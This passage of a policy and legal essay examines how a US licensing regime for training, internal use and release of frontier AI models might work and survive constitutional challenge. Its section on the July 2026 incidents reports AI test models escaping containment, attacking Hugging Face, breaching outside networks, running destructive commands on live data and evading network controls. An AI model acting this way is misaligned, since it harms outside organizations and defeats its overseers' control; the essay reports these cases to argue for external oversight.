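No bill in the table would satisfy a treaty clause that prohibited developing frontier models without a license. The last two regulate only release. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft let developers start training without approval.

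S. 5616 would need the fewest changes to require a license for release. Congress could amend section 9 to forbid deploying any model that the Under Secretary "has not approved", instead of only those the Under Secretary has prohibited. Reviews would then have to be mandatory, and the office would need the power to withdraw approval. Extending the license to training would take more work because the office's test needs a finished model. The office would have to judge a training run by other evidence, such as the developer's security and its plans for stopping the run.

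The FRONTIER Act would better fit a different kind of treaty, such as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues. That treaty relies on audits and a power to pause development, and the bill provides for licensed assessors and lets the Secretary suspend a training run. The main mismatch is that the treaty would require a pause when a model posed an unacceptable risk, while the Secretary could act only if the risk was also imminent.

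## How an approval procedure would work, and the case for and against it

No bill before Congress sets out how an official would decide whether a company may train a frontier model. Researchers have worked out many parts of such a procedure since 2023, but they disagree about whether it would be worth having.

Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, made the best-known case for licensing. They argued that fines punish a developer only after it has broken the rules, so governments might need to require a license to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop one. They wanted to cover development because someone could steal a model before its release, developers use models internally and test them on a small scale long before launch, and a company might keep a model to itself and sell only what it produces. But they thought licensing was justified only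 when there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation look inadequate, and that it could be excessive for the models of 2023.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) compares disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and finds problems with all four. Disclosure rules may demand information nobody can collect. Registration criteria may not track risk. Audits can be effective, but they are expensive and depend on the auditor's independence. A licensing office has most of these problems and also needs a standard for approval, which it usually has to write before seeing the product.

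### Who would have to apply

A licensing law could use the same threshold as the disclosure laws, 10^26 operations, because a company can tell in advance whether a training run will exceed it. But the threshold would go out of date. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) point out in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that the computation needed to train an image classifier to a given level of performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. If the computation needed for frontier models fell that fast, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026 could be matched in 2033 with about 2.3 × 10^24, and its developer wouldn't need a license.

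Lowering the threshold to keep up would bring in many more developers, and Guha and colleagues fear that the volume could overwhelm the office. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that licensing would gain a few years at most. After that, too many people could afford to train such models for anyone to police.

That is a strong objection to a permanent ban on the spread of an ability, but a weaker one to licensing the largest training runs, because the companies that spend the most will usually reach a dangerous ability first. A few years' warning would be valuable if governments used it to make DNA suppliers screen their orders or to fix vulnerable software. Heim and Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, would revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. Congress can't legislate that often, so the statute would have to let the office change the threshold within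 limits.

Some developers would ignore the rule or move abroad. A run well above 10^26 operations needs an enormous data center, which is hard to hide from a government looking for it. But a government can't inspect a data center in another country without that country's help, and refusing market access wouldn't stop a foreign company from using its model at home. Guha and colleagues draw a comparison with export controls on chips, which companies have avoided by altering their products. A treaty would close this gap in national licensing only for the countries that joined and enforced it.

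### What an official can approve before a model exists

Nobody can test a model before training it. A developer can test smaller versions and extrapolate to the finished model's general performance, but that forecast doesn't show whether the model will be able to break into a bank's computers, for example. Anderljung and colleagues hoped that researchers might learn to predict dangerous abilities from a model's data, algorithms and computing power. For now, an official deciding on a training license would have to base the decision on something other than the model's abilities.

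A licensing office could approve the developer rather than each training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. They are writing about regulation in general, but the idea suits a training license fairly well, because an inspector can examine a company's security, staff and past incidents before a run begins. One license could cover many runs, which would keep delays short. But a well-run company could then train a model far more capable than any before it without the office reviewing the plans.

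At the other extreme, the office could approve each run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes getting there in stages. Companies would first notify the government of planned runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval for particular runs, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. A frontier run takes a lot of planning, so a company could apply while still preparing. But the office would have to define a run carefully, because it couldn't review all the smaller experiments and fine-tuning that developers constantly do.

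The third approach is to approve a plan with checkpoints. Developers commonly save a copy of a model partway through training to check its progress, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest requiring a risk assessment of such copies. The company would state in its application what it will test, when, and which results would make it stop. An official might approve the plan in January and learn in April whether the results require the company to stop.

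Checkpoints seem the most sensible basis for a training license, and the developer would have to pass a check first. The Federal Aviation Administration similarly certifies both airlines and aircraft designs. Checkpoints wouldn't catch an ability that nobody tested for, but they would let officials act on evidence that didn't exist when the developer applied.

### The standard and the burden of proof

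An application could be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Nuclear plant operators already prepare safety cases. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests that a safety case for a training run would cover the expected capabilities and risks, information security, and plans for testing. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) favors requiring a safety case for a model's release before its development begins. That seems too early, because the developer would have to defend a product it hadn't made. The safety case for training should mostly concern security and containment, and the developer can submit one for release once it has a model to test.

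The office then needs a standard for judging the case. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said in spring 2026 that the administration was considering a process for releasing models "after they've been proven safe", according to CSIS. No existing test can prove a model safe. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a test's questions can significantly change a model's results, and that nobody can anticipate every way AI might cause harm. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, argues that if developers can't eliminate their own models' errors, a government certificate would offer at most "a false sense of security". Guha and colleagues add that safety tests work best when they imitate a product's actual use, as crash tests do, but that the makers of a general-purpose model can't list all its uses.

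This is the best argument against licensing, but it is weaker than it seems. A driving license doesn't certify that the driver will never crash, and the office could likewise ask a narrower question, such as whether a model gives a novice significantly more help with a biological weapon than the novice could get without it. Anderljung and colleagues define danger by this kind of comparison. Guha and colleagues, who are much more skeptical of licensing, make a similar one. They found that Wikipedia gave pointers much like those students had got from chatbots in a widely reported 2023 exercise on starting a pandemic. If they are right, a comparative standard would have cleared those chatbots.

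One way to apply the standard is a randomized trial, an idea Scholefield and colleagues credit to a researcher named Righetti. Some novices would attempt the laboratory work with the model's help and others without it, presumably using a harmless substitute for the pathogen. The trial would be slow and expensive, but a minister could understand the result. No comparable trial exists for a model that might evade human control, so officials would have to judge the developer's containment and monitoring instead, which would give them weaker evidence.

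The burden of proof may matter more than the wording of the standard. Righetti assumes that policymakers will need to show that a model is dangerous, whereas Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Righetti also observes that tests are better at ruling out danger than at proving it. A model that can't answer questions about biology is probably no use to a terrorist, but one that answers them well isn't necessarily dangerous. As models improve, fewer of them will do badly on these tests, so more applications will end in doubt. Whoever has the burden of proof will lose those cases. That is usually the government under a suspension power and the company under a license.

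Putting the whole burden of proof on developers could turn licensing into a ban if the standard were vague. It would be fairer to make them prove the things they control, including their security, their containment and whether they did the required tests properly. To refuse a company that had proved all of that, the office would have to identify a specific danger in writing.

### Delay, and the record on drugs and reactors

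Opponents often cite the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs may be sold in the United States. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* quotes two of the agency's critics, who wrote that "a regulator unfamiliar with a new technology is a fearful regulator". Officials do have a reason to be slow, since the public will blame them if a product they approved causes a disaster but rarely hears about a useful product they delayed.

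The FDA's record shows that a slow agency can get faster. Its median review of standard and priority applications took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, according to figures that Guha and colleagues cite. In 1992, Congress let the agency charge companies fees in return for deadlines, and by 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months. But the researchers behind the figures suspected that some of the time saved came from relying on weaker evidence.

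The FDA often refuses a new drug at first and approves it later, after the company returns with more data. Sacks and colleagues examined 302 applications for new drugs in a 2014 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and found that the agency had approved half of them on the first attempt and nearly three-quarters eventually.

Reactor approvals take longer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received the application for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in March 2008 and granted the license in February 2012. In January 2022, after almost two years, it refused the startup Oklo permission to build a small reactor because the company hadn't supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety systems. A refusal rate for reactors would be misleading, since companies with weak applications often withdraw them before the commission decides. In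 May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors.

These figures give only a rough idea of what to expect for AI. A company can spread the cost of a four-year wait over the decades a reactor runs, and a drug's formula doesn't change while the FDA reviews it. Carpenter (2024), a Harvard political scientist, complained that people were comparing AI regulation with the FDA through "vague metaphors". In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) later identified several places where the drug model fits frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define, and the possible harms are so uncertain that regulators may be unable to put probabilities on them.

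An AI license would need much shorter deadlines, perhaps 90 days for training, 30 for internal use and 60 for release. The office could extend a deadline once, with written reasons. The statute would also have to specify what happens if the office misses a deadline. Treating silence as approval, as the EU does for some real-world tests, would be too risky here, but if silence counted as refusal, officials could block a project by ignoring it. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the activity on hold but let the company ask a court to order a decision within ten days.

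### Conditions, updates and published weights

A license that covered only the version of a model that officials had tested would soon be out of date, because developers often fix bugs and retrain models. Guha and colleagues ask when an update is substantial enough to require a new application. The FDA has the same difficulty with medical devices that use AI. It approved the first in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024, so prior approval of AI is already routine where the software has one defined job. The agency has begun to accept "predetermined change control plans", under which it approves certain updates in advance. These plans don't cover use in a new setting or on a different group of patients.

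A frontier license could have a similar plan. The developer might be free to fix bugs and tighten safeguards, but would need new approval before it weakened a safeguard, gave the model unsupervised internet access or trained it much further. The office could suspend the license immediately in an emergency. In other cases, it should give the developer notice and a hearing before revoking the license. A court should be able to review both suspensions and revocations.

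Revoking approval does nothing once a developer has published the model's weights, so officials would be right to be stricter about open models. But outsiders can study open models and find flaws, and Guha and colleagues warn that licensing may make it harder for users to expose harms. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about thousands of apps depending on one company's model, because a single security flaw would then affect them all. Anderljung and colleagues agree that open models can be an important public good, but would hold back the weights of a potentially dangerous model until its developer could show that releasing them was safe.

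The office could handle this in steps. A company would first offer the model through its own servers, and could apply to publish the weights after several months without a serious finding. Academics would have to wait for the weights, which is a drawback. Models below the threshold would need no license, so developers could release most open models as they do today.

### Political favoritism

The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argues that an official with power over AI releases would probably punish companies the government dislikes, and that the danger is especially high for a product people use to express themselves. The June letter to Anthropic is a reason to take this concern seriously. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes the federal arrangements that followed the letter as de facto licensing. As of mid-October, the administration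 had not published the framework behind them, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

But the government exercised that power without a licensing statute. A statute could require published criteria, written reasons and an appeal, and could give the decision to a body that the president doesn't directly control. A determined administration might still abuse the power, but a company that had met the published criteria could show that to a judge. Even the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes mandatory approval, objects in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) to the uncertainty that informal government influence creates. It prefers voluntary joint testing by officials and companies, which would be quicker, but a company could withdraw if the tests went badly.

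### Staff, fees and the advantage to big companies

The United States doesn't yet have an office that could do this work. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory vetting before release but considers the $15 million budget of the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) too small to assess models systematically. The FDA charges more than $4 million for one new drug application with clinical data, so four such fees would exceed CAISI's budget. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had nearly 3,000 staff in 2024, bills applicants roughly $300 an hour.

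An AI office would need far fewer people, because it would review perhaps a few dozen models a year, but it would compete for staff with some of the best-paying companies in the world. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of the work by Guha and colleagues, warns that creating the agency and its criteria would take months, if not years. Fees would help fund the office but could also make it dependent on the companies it regulates, so it should charge for reviewing an application regardless of the outcome.

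Separating testing from licensing would probably help. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, suggests that the UK's AI Security Institute might do best as a source of expertise for an independent regulator. Some people fear that companies would cooperate less with the institute if it could also punish them. In the United States, CAISI could test the models and another office could decide whether to license them.

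The most common economic objection is that licensing protects established companies. AEI argues that they can absorb the costs of approval more easily than startups can. Kapoor and Narayanan go further and call the industry's lobbying for licenses regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, and *Frontier AI Regulation* had some co-authors who worked at OpenAI. Drug regulation gives some idea of the possible costs. Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new medicine to market, although that figure covers all the research as well as the approval.

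How much this matters for AI depends on the threshold. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations might occupy 100,000 chips for 145 days and, at $2 per chip per hour, cost about $700 million. A $5 million license fee would add less than 1%, and computing costs would remain the main barrier for a startup even if tests and lawyers cost much more than the fee. A run of 10^24 operations would cost about $1.4 million at the same rate, and the fee would be several times that. Low thresholds like those in the draft treaties would therefore need lower fees or subsidies for small developers, which Anderljung and colleagues also recommend.

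Capture can also happen when officials know less than the people they regulate and come to rely on them. Anderljung and colleagues suggest rotating officials between roles, consulting a wide range of interest groups and making regulators wait before they take jobs in the industry. These measures are sensible, but they would make it harder to recruit engineers who expect to return to a laboratory.

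### One model, three approvals

Suppose a company called Alder wants to train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, on the chips described above. It needs separate permission to train the model, use it internally and release it, and the office has the 90-, 30- and 60-day deadlines suggested earlier.

Alder applies for its training license on November 1, 2027. It submits test results from its previous model and from small versions of the new one, a security audit, and a plan with two checkpoints. The office approves the plan on January 30, 2028, on condition that Alder tests the model only on computers with no route to the internet. The office's inspectors visit the test facility to check that Alder meets this condition.

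Training starts on March 1. The run passes 10^26 operations on March 30, and Alder saves a copy for testing while training continues. The results are close to its forecast. At the halfway point, on May 12, the saved copy is far better at finding software flaws than Alder had predicted, which triggers one of the stop rules. Alder halts the run for a week while it improves its security, and the office agrees that it may continue. Training ends on July 31.

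Alder applies the same day to use the model internally, and the office can test the finished model for the first time. On August 30 it allows Alder's staff to use the model for programming and research but not to train a successor. Alder must keep logs of this use that inspectors can read. Lorica is generally wary of new rules, but in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) he considers evaluating models before companies use them to build successors one of the more practical proposals. He asks who would set the criteria and make the decision. Here the office does both. It would also have to decide whether letting a coding agent improve the training software already counts as building a successor, which Lorica also asks.

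On October 2, Alder applies to release the model. On December 1, the office approves access through Alder's servers but doesn't allow the company to publish the weights.

| Decision | Applied | Decided | What the official can examine | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | November 1, 2027 | January 30, 2028 | Earlier and smaller models, security, the stop rules | What the new model will be able to do |
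| Internal use | July 31, 2028 | August 30, 2028 | The finished model and both checkpoint reports | How it behaves in months of real work |
| Release | October 2, 2028 | December 1, 2028 | Logs of internal use and outside tests | What millions of users will try |

The office has the least evidence at the stage when refusing approval would prevent the most. In January, it can stop the model from being made but has only forecasts to go on. By December, it has good evidence, but the model has existed for four months and someone could already have stolen it. Separate approvals don't solve this problem, but they spare the office from settling everything at the start.

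Alder waits 123 days between the end of training and release, and officials account for at most 90 of them. Alder would have spent some of that time on its own tests anyway. The delay would still put it at a disadvantage if a foreign competitor didn't have to wait.

### The incidents of July 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models under test makes the arguments on both sides easier to judge. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes other incidents in which test models escaped to probe outside networks and coding agents ran destructive commands on live data. None of these incidents killed large numbers of people or did billions of dollars in damage.

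A license required only for public release would not have covered the July attack, which happened during testing. A training license would have applied only if it also regulated testing. Supporters of licensing can fairly say that this confirms the 2023 argument for starting at the development stage. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* used different reasoning to reach a compatible conclusion, that licensing alone is not enough, especially if it covers only models above a certain level of capability.

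It is much less certain that a license would have prevented the attack. OpenAI presumably thought its test environment was isolated, and an official reading a description of it might well have agreed. An inspector who tried to break out of it would have had a better chance of finding the weakness. The standard for refusal would also have mattered, because the attack probably did not meet the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk. Under a testing condition, officials should therefore check whether the containment works, without having to predict a death toll.

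Opponents can point out that the companies paused work without a licensing law. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic had found that its models had breached outside organizations during tests. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses suggest that developers will sometimes stop voluntarily. They also weaken the claim that a wait of a few weeks would ruin a leading company.

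But OpenAI itself decided what to stop and when to resume. On September 20, an agent in one of its training runs got around the company's network controls again, as the Press Trust of India reported, and OpenAI announced a broader pause. Someone outside the company should probably have checked the repairs before training resumed in August. An official might also have missed the remaining weakness, but could have required every developer with a similar setup to fix it, including those that hadn't had an incident and didn't want to fall behind by pausing alone.

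## What US law would require of an approval system

When OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, no American official had clear legal authority to make the company wait for an outside inspection. Only a statute could reliably create that authority, and companies would challenge the statute under the Constitution's rules on federal power, free speech and fair procedure.

### Why a treaty is not enough

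A treaty duty to license frontier AI wouldn't bind American companies until Congress passed a statute, unless the treaty was self-executing, meaning that courts could apply it directly. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must reconsider the cases of 51 Mexicans whom police had not told of their right to consular help. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, Texas refused in José Ernesto Medellín's case, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas. The international court's ruling bound the United States under international law, but Congress had passed no law making it binding on Texas, and the president couldn't make one himself.

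A treaty promise to set up a licensing system would even more clearly need an act of Congress, because it describes a law that the country has yet to pass. In the Federalist Society's *Medellin v. Texas, Part I*, one contributor argues that a treaty promising implementing legislation "does exactly that and nothing more". Verdict's *The Supreme Court Ducks a Treaty Power Question but Raises Broader Questions* (2014) explains that the Chemical Weapons Convention needed an act of Congress for the same reason, since it obliges governments to prevent private parties from making or using chemical weapons.

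Congress probably doesn't need a treaty to pass a licensing law, because it can regulate interstate commerce. A frontier developer buys chips and electricity worth hundreds of millions of dollars to make a product for a national market. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because home growing could affect the wider market. By the same reasoning, Congress could probably require a license for a model that a company trains only for internal use.

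Congress can fall back on the treaty power when its other powers fall short. Two federal trial courts struck down a 1913 law protecting migratory birds, ruling that it exceeded Congress's powers. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, to protect the birds, and Congress passed a new statute. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld that statute as a means of carrying out the treaty.

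That precedent still stands, but the Court has become more careful about the statutes that implement treaties. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* describes how Carol Anne Bond spread a toxic chemical on the mailbox, door knob and car of a woman her husband had got pregnant. Federal prosecutors charged her under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2014, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the law didn't cover a local assault that caused a minor thumb burn, because Congress hadn't clearly said it did. Bradley (2014), in *Bond, Clear Statement Requirements, and Political Process*, points out that the Court avoided deciding how far the treaty power extends. Three justices would have held that the prosecution exceeded Congress's powers.

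A licensing statute should therefore cite the commerce power as well as any treaty. It should say explicitly that it covers university projects, internal use and training within a single state, rather than leave a judge to infer this from the treaty's purpose.

### Two ways to approve an agreement

Under Article II of the Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. After ratification, Congress would still have to pass the licensing law, which needs a majority in each house and usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate.

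The alternative is a congressional-executive agreement, which both houses approve by ordinary legislation. It binds the United States internationally just as a treaty does. The Senate passed the bill approving the North American Free Trade Agreement by 61 votes to 38 in 1993. In 2012, a UN treaty on the rights of people with disabilities failed in the Senate by the same vote, because a treaty needs a two-thirds majority.

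Approval by both houses seems better suited to AI licensing than a treaty, because one bill could approve the agreement, create the licensing office and set the penalties. With a separate treaty, the United States might ratify and then spend years in breach while Congress argued about the licensing law. Arms control agreements don't have to be treaties, although some senators would object that they should be. A 1961 law lets the president accept militarily significant limits on American forces or armaments either by treaty or under further legislation, and both houses approved the 1972 interim agreement on Soviet and American missiles.

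### Why Congress can't simply use New York's office

New York already has an office for frontier AI, but Congress can't order it to run a federal approval system. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal requirement that local police chiefs run background checks on handgun buyers. Under this rule against "commandeering", Congress may regulate companies and individuals directly but may not make state officials run a federal program. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court extended the rule to orders not to legislate, striking down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting.

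Congress could ask for New York's help instead. It could pay states that agreed to process applications, or let each state choose between running a program that met federal standards and leaving the work to a federal regulator. The Supreme Court upheld a similar choice for surface coal mining in 1981. A federal office would still have to handle applications from the states that declined.

### Whether a state could require approval itself

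States license doctors, electricians and casinos, and nothing in the Constitution prevents them in principle from licensing AI developers. But under the dormant Commerce Clause, they may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made the limit easier for states to satisfy. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, and nearly all the farms that had to change were in other states. The Supreme Court upheld the ban and rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it controls conduct in other states. The justices disagreed about when courts should use *Pike* balancing, which weighs a law's local benefits against its burden on commerce.

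California could follow the approach of its pork law and forbid companies from offering Californians a frontier model unless they had trained it under an approved safety plan, even if the data center was in Texas. A rule requiring a Texas company to get a license to train a model in Texas for Texans would be much harder to defend, because it would regulate people with no connection to California. Developers would also argue under *Pike* that 50 separate state reviews would slow every release. California would answer that a dangerous model can harm Californians wherever its developer is, which is a better local justification than the one for the pork ban.

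xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has already tried the commerce argument against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. It sued in April 2026 and complained that the law covers any system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer is, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). After *Ross*, such effects outside the state are not enough on their own.

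Foreign policy is a second limit. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose their Holocaust-era policies, because it conflicted with the president's agreements with European governments on how to settle claims. So even a state law that only requires disclosure can interfere with diplomacy. An ordinary safety license probably wouldn't, but it might if the United States had agreed with China on a single procedure for approving models and California refused to license a model that had passed it.

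### The executive order against state AI laws

President Trump has tried to discourage state regulation without waiting for Congress. His Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and gives several agencies jobs:

- The Attorney General must set up a task force whose only responsibility is to challenge state AI laws in court.
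- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that have them.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.
- The president's advisers must draft a bill to preempt state laws that conflict with the policy.

Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption, but a president can't preempt state law just by announcing a policy. *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, a Baker Botts article in JD Supra, explains that the task force's existence doesn't change any company's duties. For those duties to change, the Commerce Department has to refer a state law, the Justice Department has to sue, and a judge has to block the law. The Federal Communications Commission could preempt state law only if Congress had given it authority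 over AI developers, which is doubtful.

The Justice Department joined xAI's case in April, apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). The department argued that Colorado's law violates equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between races and sexes. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that xAI then agreed to postpone its request for an injunction until the state had finished writing rules, and that Colorado won't enforce the law against xAI until the court decides that request. The equal protection argument doesn't obviously apply to a license that concerns pathogens or the theft of weights, so the case offers little guidance on whether a state could require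 one.

One passage in the order might encourage a state to require training licenses. It bars the advisers' bill from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", and a state could present a training license as a permit for very large computing jobs. But the passage limits only what the advisers recommend, and Congress can ignore it.

The power to stop state licenses lies mainly with Congress. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the three-year freeze in the June 2026 House discussion draft would have covered state laws "targeting the development of AI models", which would clearly include a law requiring a license to train one. A federal license might also displace state ones without an express ban. The Supreme Court decided in 1983 that federal law alone governs the radiation safety of nuclear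 plants, although California could still halt new plants for economic reasons. A federal AI statute should therefore specify whether a state may refuse a model that the federal government has approved.

### When a license restrains speech

A prior restraint is an official act that stops speech before it happens, and American courts presume it unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government would have had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

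Licensing can be lawful under a less demanding test. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, an earlier version of *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, call licensing an administrative prior restraint, which is valid if the procedure protects the applicant. The rule comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted they would have approved it. The Supreme Court still overturned his conviction, because a refused applicant could have waited a very long time for a judge to rule. Mark and Scher list four safeguards drawn from *Freedman* and related cases: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify refusal.

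Export licenses for encryption provided the best test of these safeguards on software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the version programmers write and read. The government told him he needed a license. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an invalid prior restraint.

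| Safeguard | Encryption rules that the panel rejected | A license to release an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | Officials asked whether an export suited national security and foreign policy | Named dangers and published tests |
| Prompt decision | 90 days, but no limit once a case went to the president | A fixed limit, such as 60 days, with any extension also limited |
| Access to a court | No meaningful review | A fast hearing on the merits |
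| Burden on the government | Officials never had to go to court | The office must prove the danger |

The panel opinion in Bernstein's favor is not binding precedent, because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case and then never ruled. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) involved a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online for his course. A federal appeals court agreed that source code is speech, but said judges must consider what code does as well as what it expresses. It sent the case back without deciding whether the licensing requirement was valid.

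The last row of the table conflicts with what many supporters of AI licensing want. They want the developer to prove that its model is safe, whereas *Freedman* made the censor prove that a film was unlawful. The compromise suggested earlier, in which the company proves its security and containment and the office must identify a specific danger, would fit the *Freedman* safeguards fairly well. The Court has also relaxed those safeguards for licenses that don't depend on content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it held that a permit rule for large park events didn't need the *Freedman* procedure, because officials weren't judging what anyone planned to say.

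### Is a model speech, conduct or a product?

All this matters only if a licensing law restricts speech, which lawyers dispute. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that source code deserves protection when people use it to explain ideas to one another, but that weights mostly tell a machine what to do, and even experts can't read them. He borrows law professor Orin Kerr's argument that a padlock isn't speech, even though handing someone a padlock is the best way to show how it works. On this view, a model is closer to a product than to speech, and a training run is conduct.

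Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, replies that people can't read the etchings on a CD-ROM either, and regards a language model's weights as an encoded version of its training text. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated choosing and arranging other people's speech as expression, even when a company does it with algorithms. Developers make similar choices about training data. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. Paradis concludes that laws on a model's size, development or distribution must pass strict scrutiny, meaning they must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

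His argument works best against a law that controls what goes into the training data. A threshold of 10^26 operations applies equally to the Fox model and the MSNBC model. Opponents could still cite *Minneapolis Star* (1983), in which the Court struck down a special tax on paper and ink even though the tax didn't depend on what newspapers printed. Only the largest publishers used enough paper and ink to owe it, much as only a few developers would exceed a compute threshold. But Minnesota wanted revenue and could have raised it with a general tax. A government trying to stop the theft of a dangerous model has a much better reason to single out the biggest training runs.

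A model's answers are harder to treat as a mere product. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that a model intends nothing, so its output isn't speech and users have no speech right to receive it. Salib also rejects protection in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), and warns that protection would threaten safety laws. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues instead that outputs are information the public has a right to receive. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat text that a person produces with a model as amplified human speech and protect it, without giving the model rights of its own.

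TechFreedom's view seems more likely to prevail on outputs, because the Supreme Court has long protected readers as well as authors. In 1965, it struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office to deliver communist mail from abroad, although the foreign senders had no clear rights. Even Rozenshtein accepts that a limit on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all. A training license is therefore legally safer than a release license, and a ban only on publishing weights is safer than one that also blocks access through the developer's servers.

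The grounds for refusal may matter as much as the stage. If an official refuses a license because thieves could copy the model's weights, the decision doesn't depend on content. A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. A court might apply the more demanding strict scrutiny if the official refuses because the model explains how to grow a pathogen, since that decision depends on the model's answers. Refusing a model because the government dislikes the political views in its answers would almost certainly be unconstitutional, so a US office couldn't copy much of China's review.

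An approval system could survive strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court let Congress ban legal training for designated terrorist groups without proof that an attack was near. They think this would help justify limits aimed at biological weapons risk, but that some judges would find loss of control too abstract. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because the ban covered help coordinated with those groups, while a developer releases a model to everyone. *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) may help the government more. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, and upheld it because of the risk that China would collect users' data.

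Limits on research papers would be the hardest to defend. The MIRI agreement would restrict some AI research, and Mark and Scher think that classifying such work would have to meet the Pentagon Papers standard. In 1979, a judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after another publication revealed similar information. A licensing law will be much easier to defend if it covers training runs but not research papers.

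### Disclosure laws carry a First Amendment risk too

A government that only requires disclosure still faces First Amendment limits, because it is making companies speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that courts choose among three tests. The easiest to satisfy, from the *Zauderer* case, allows a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product if the duty is reasonable. Intermediate scrutiny applies to other commercial speech, and strict scrutiny is the default for everything else.

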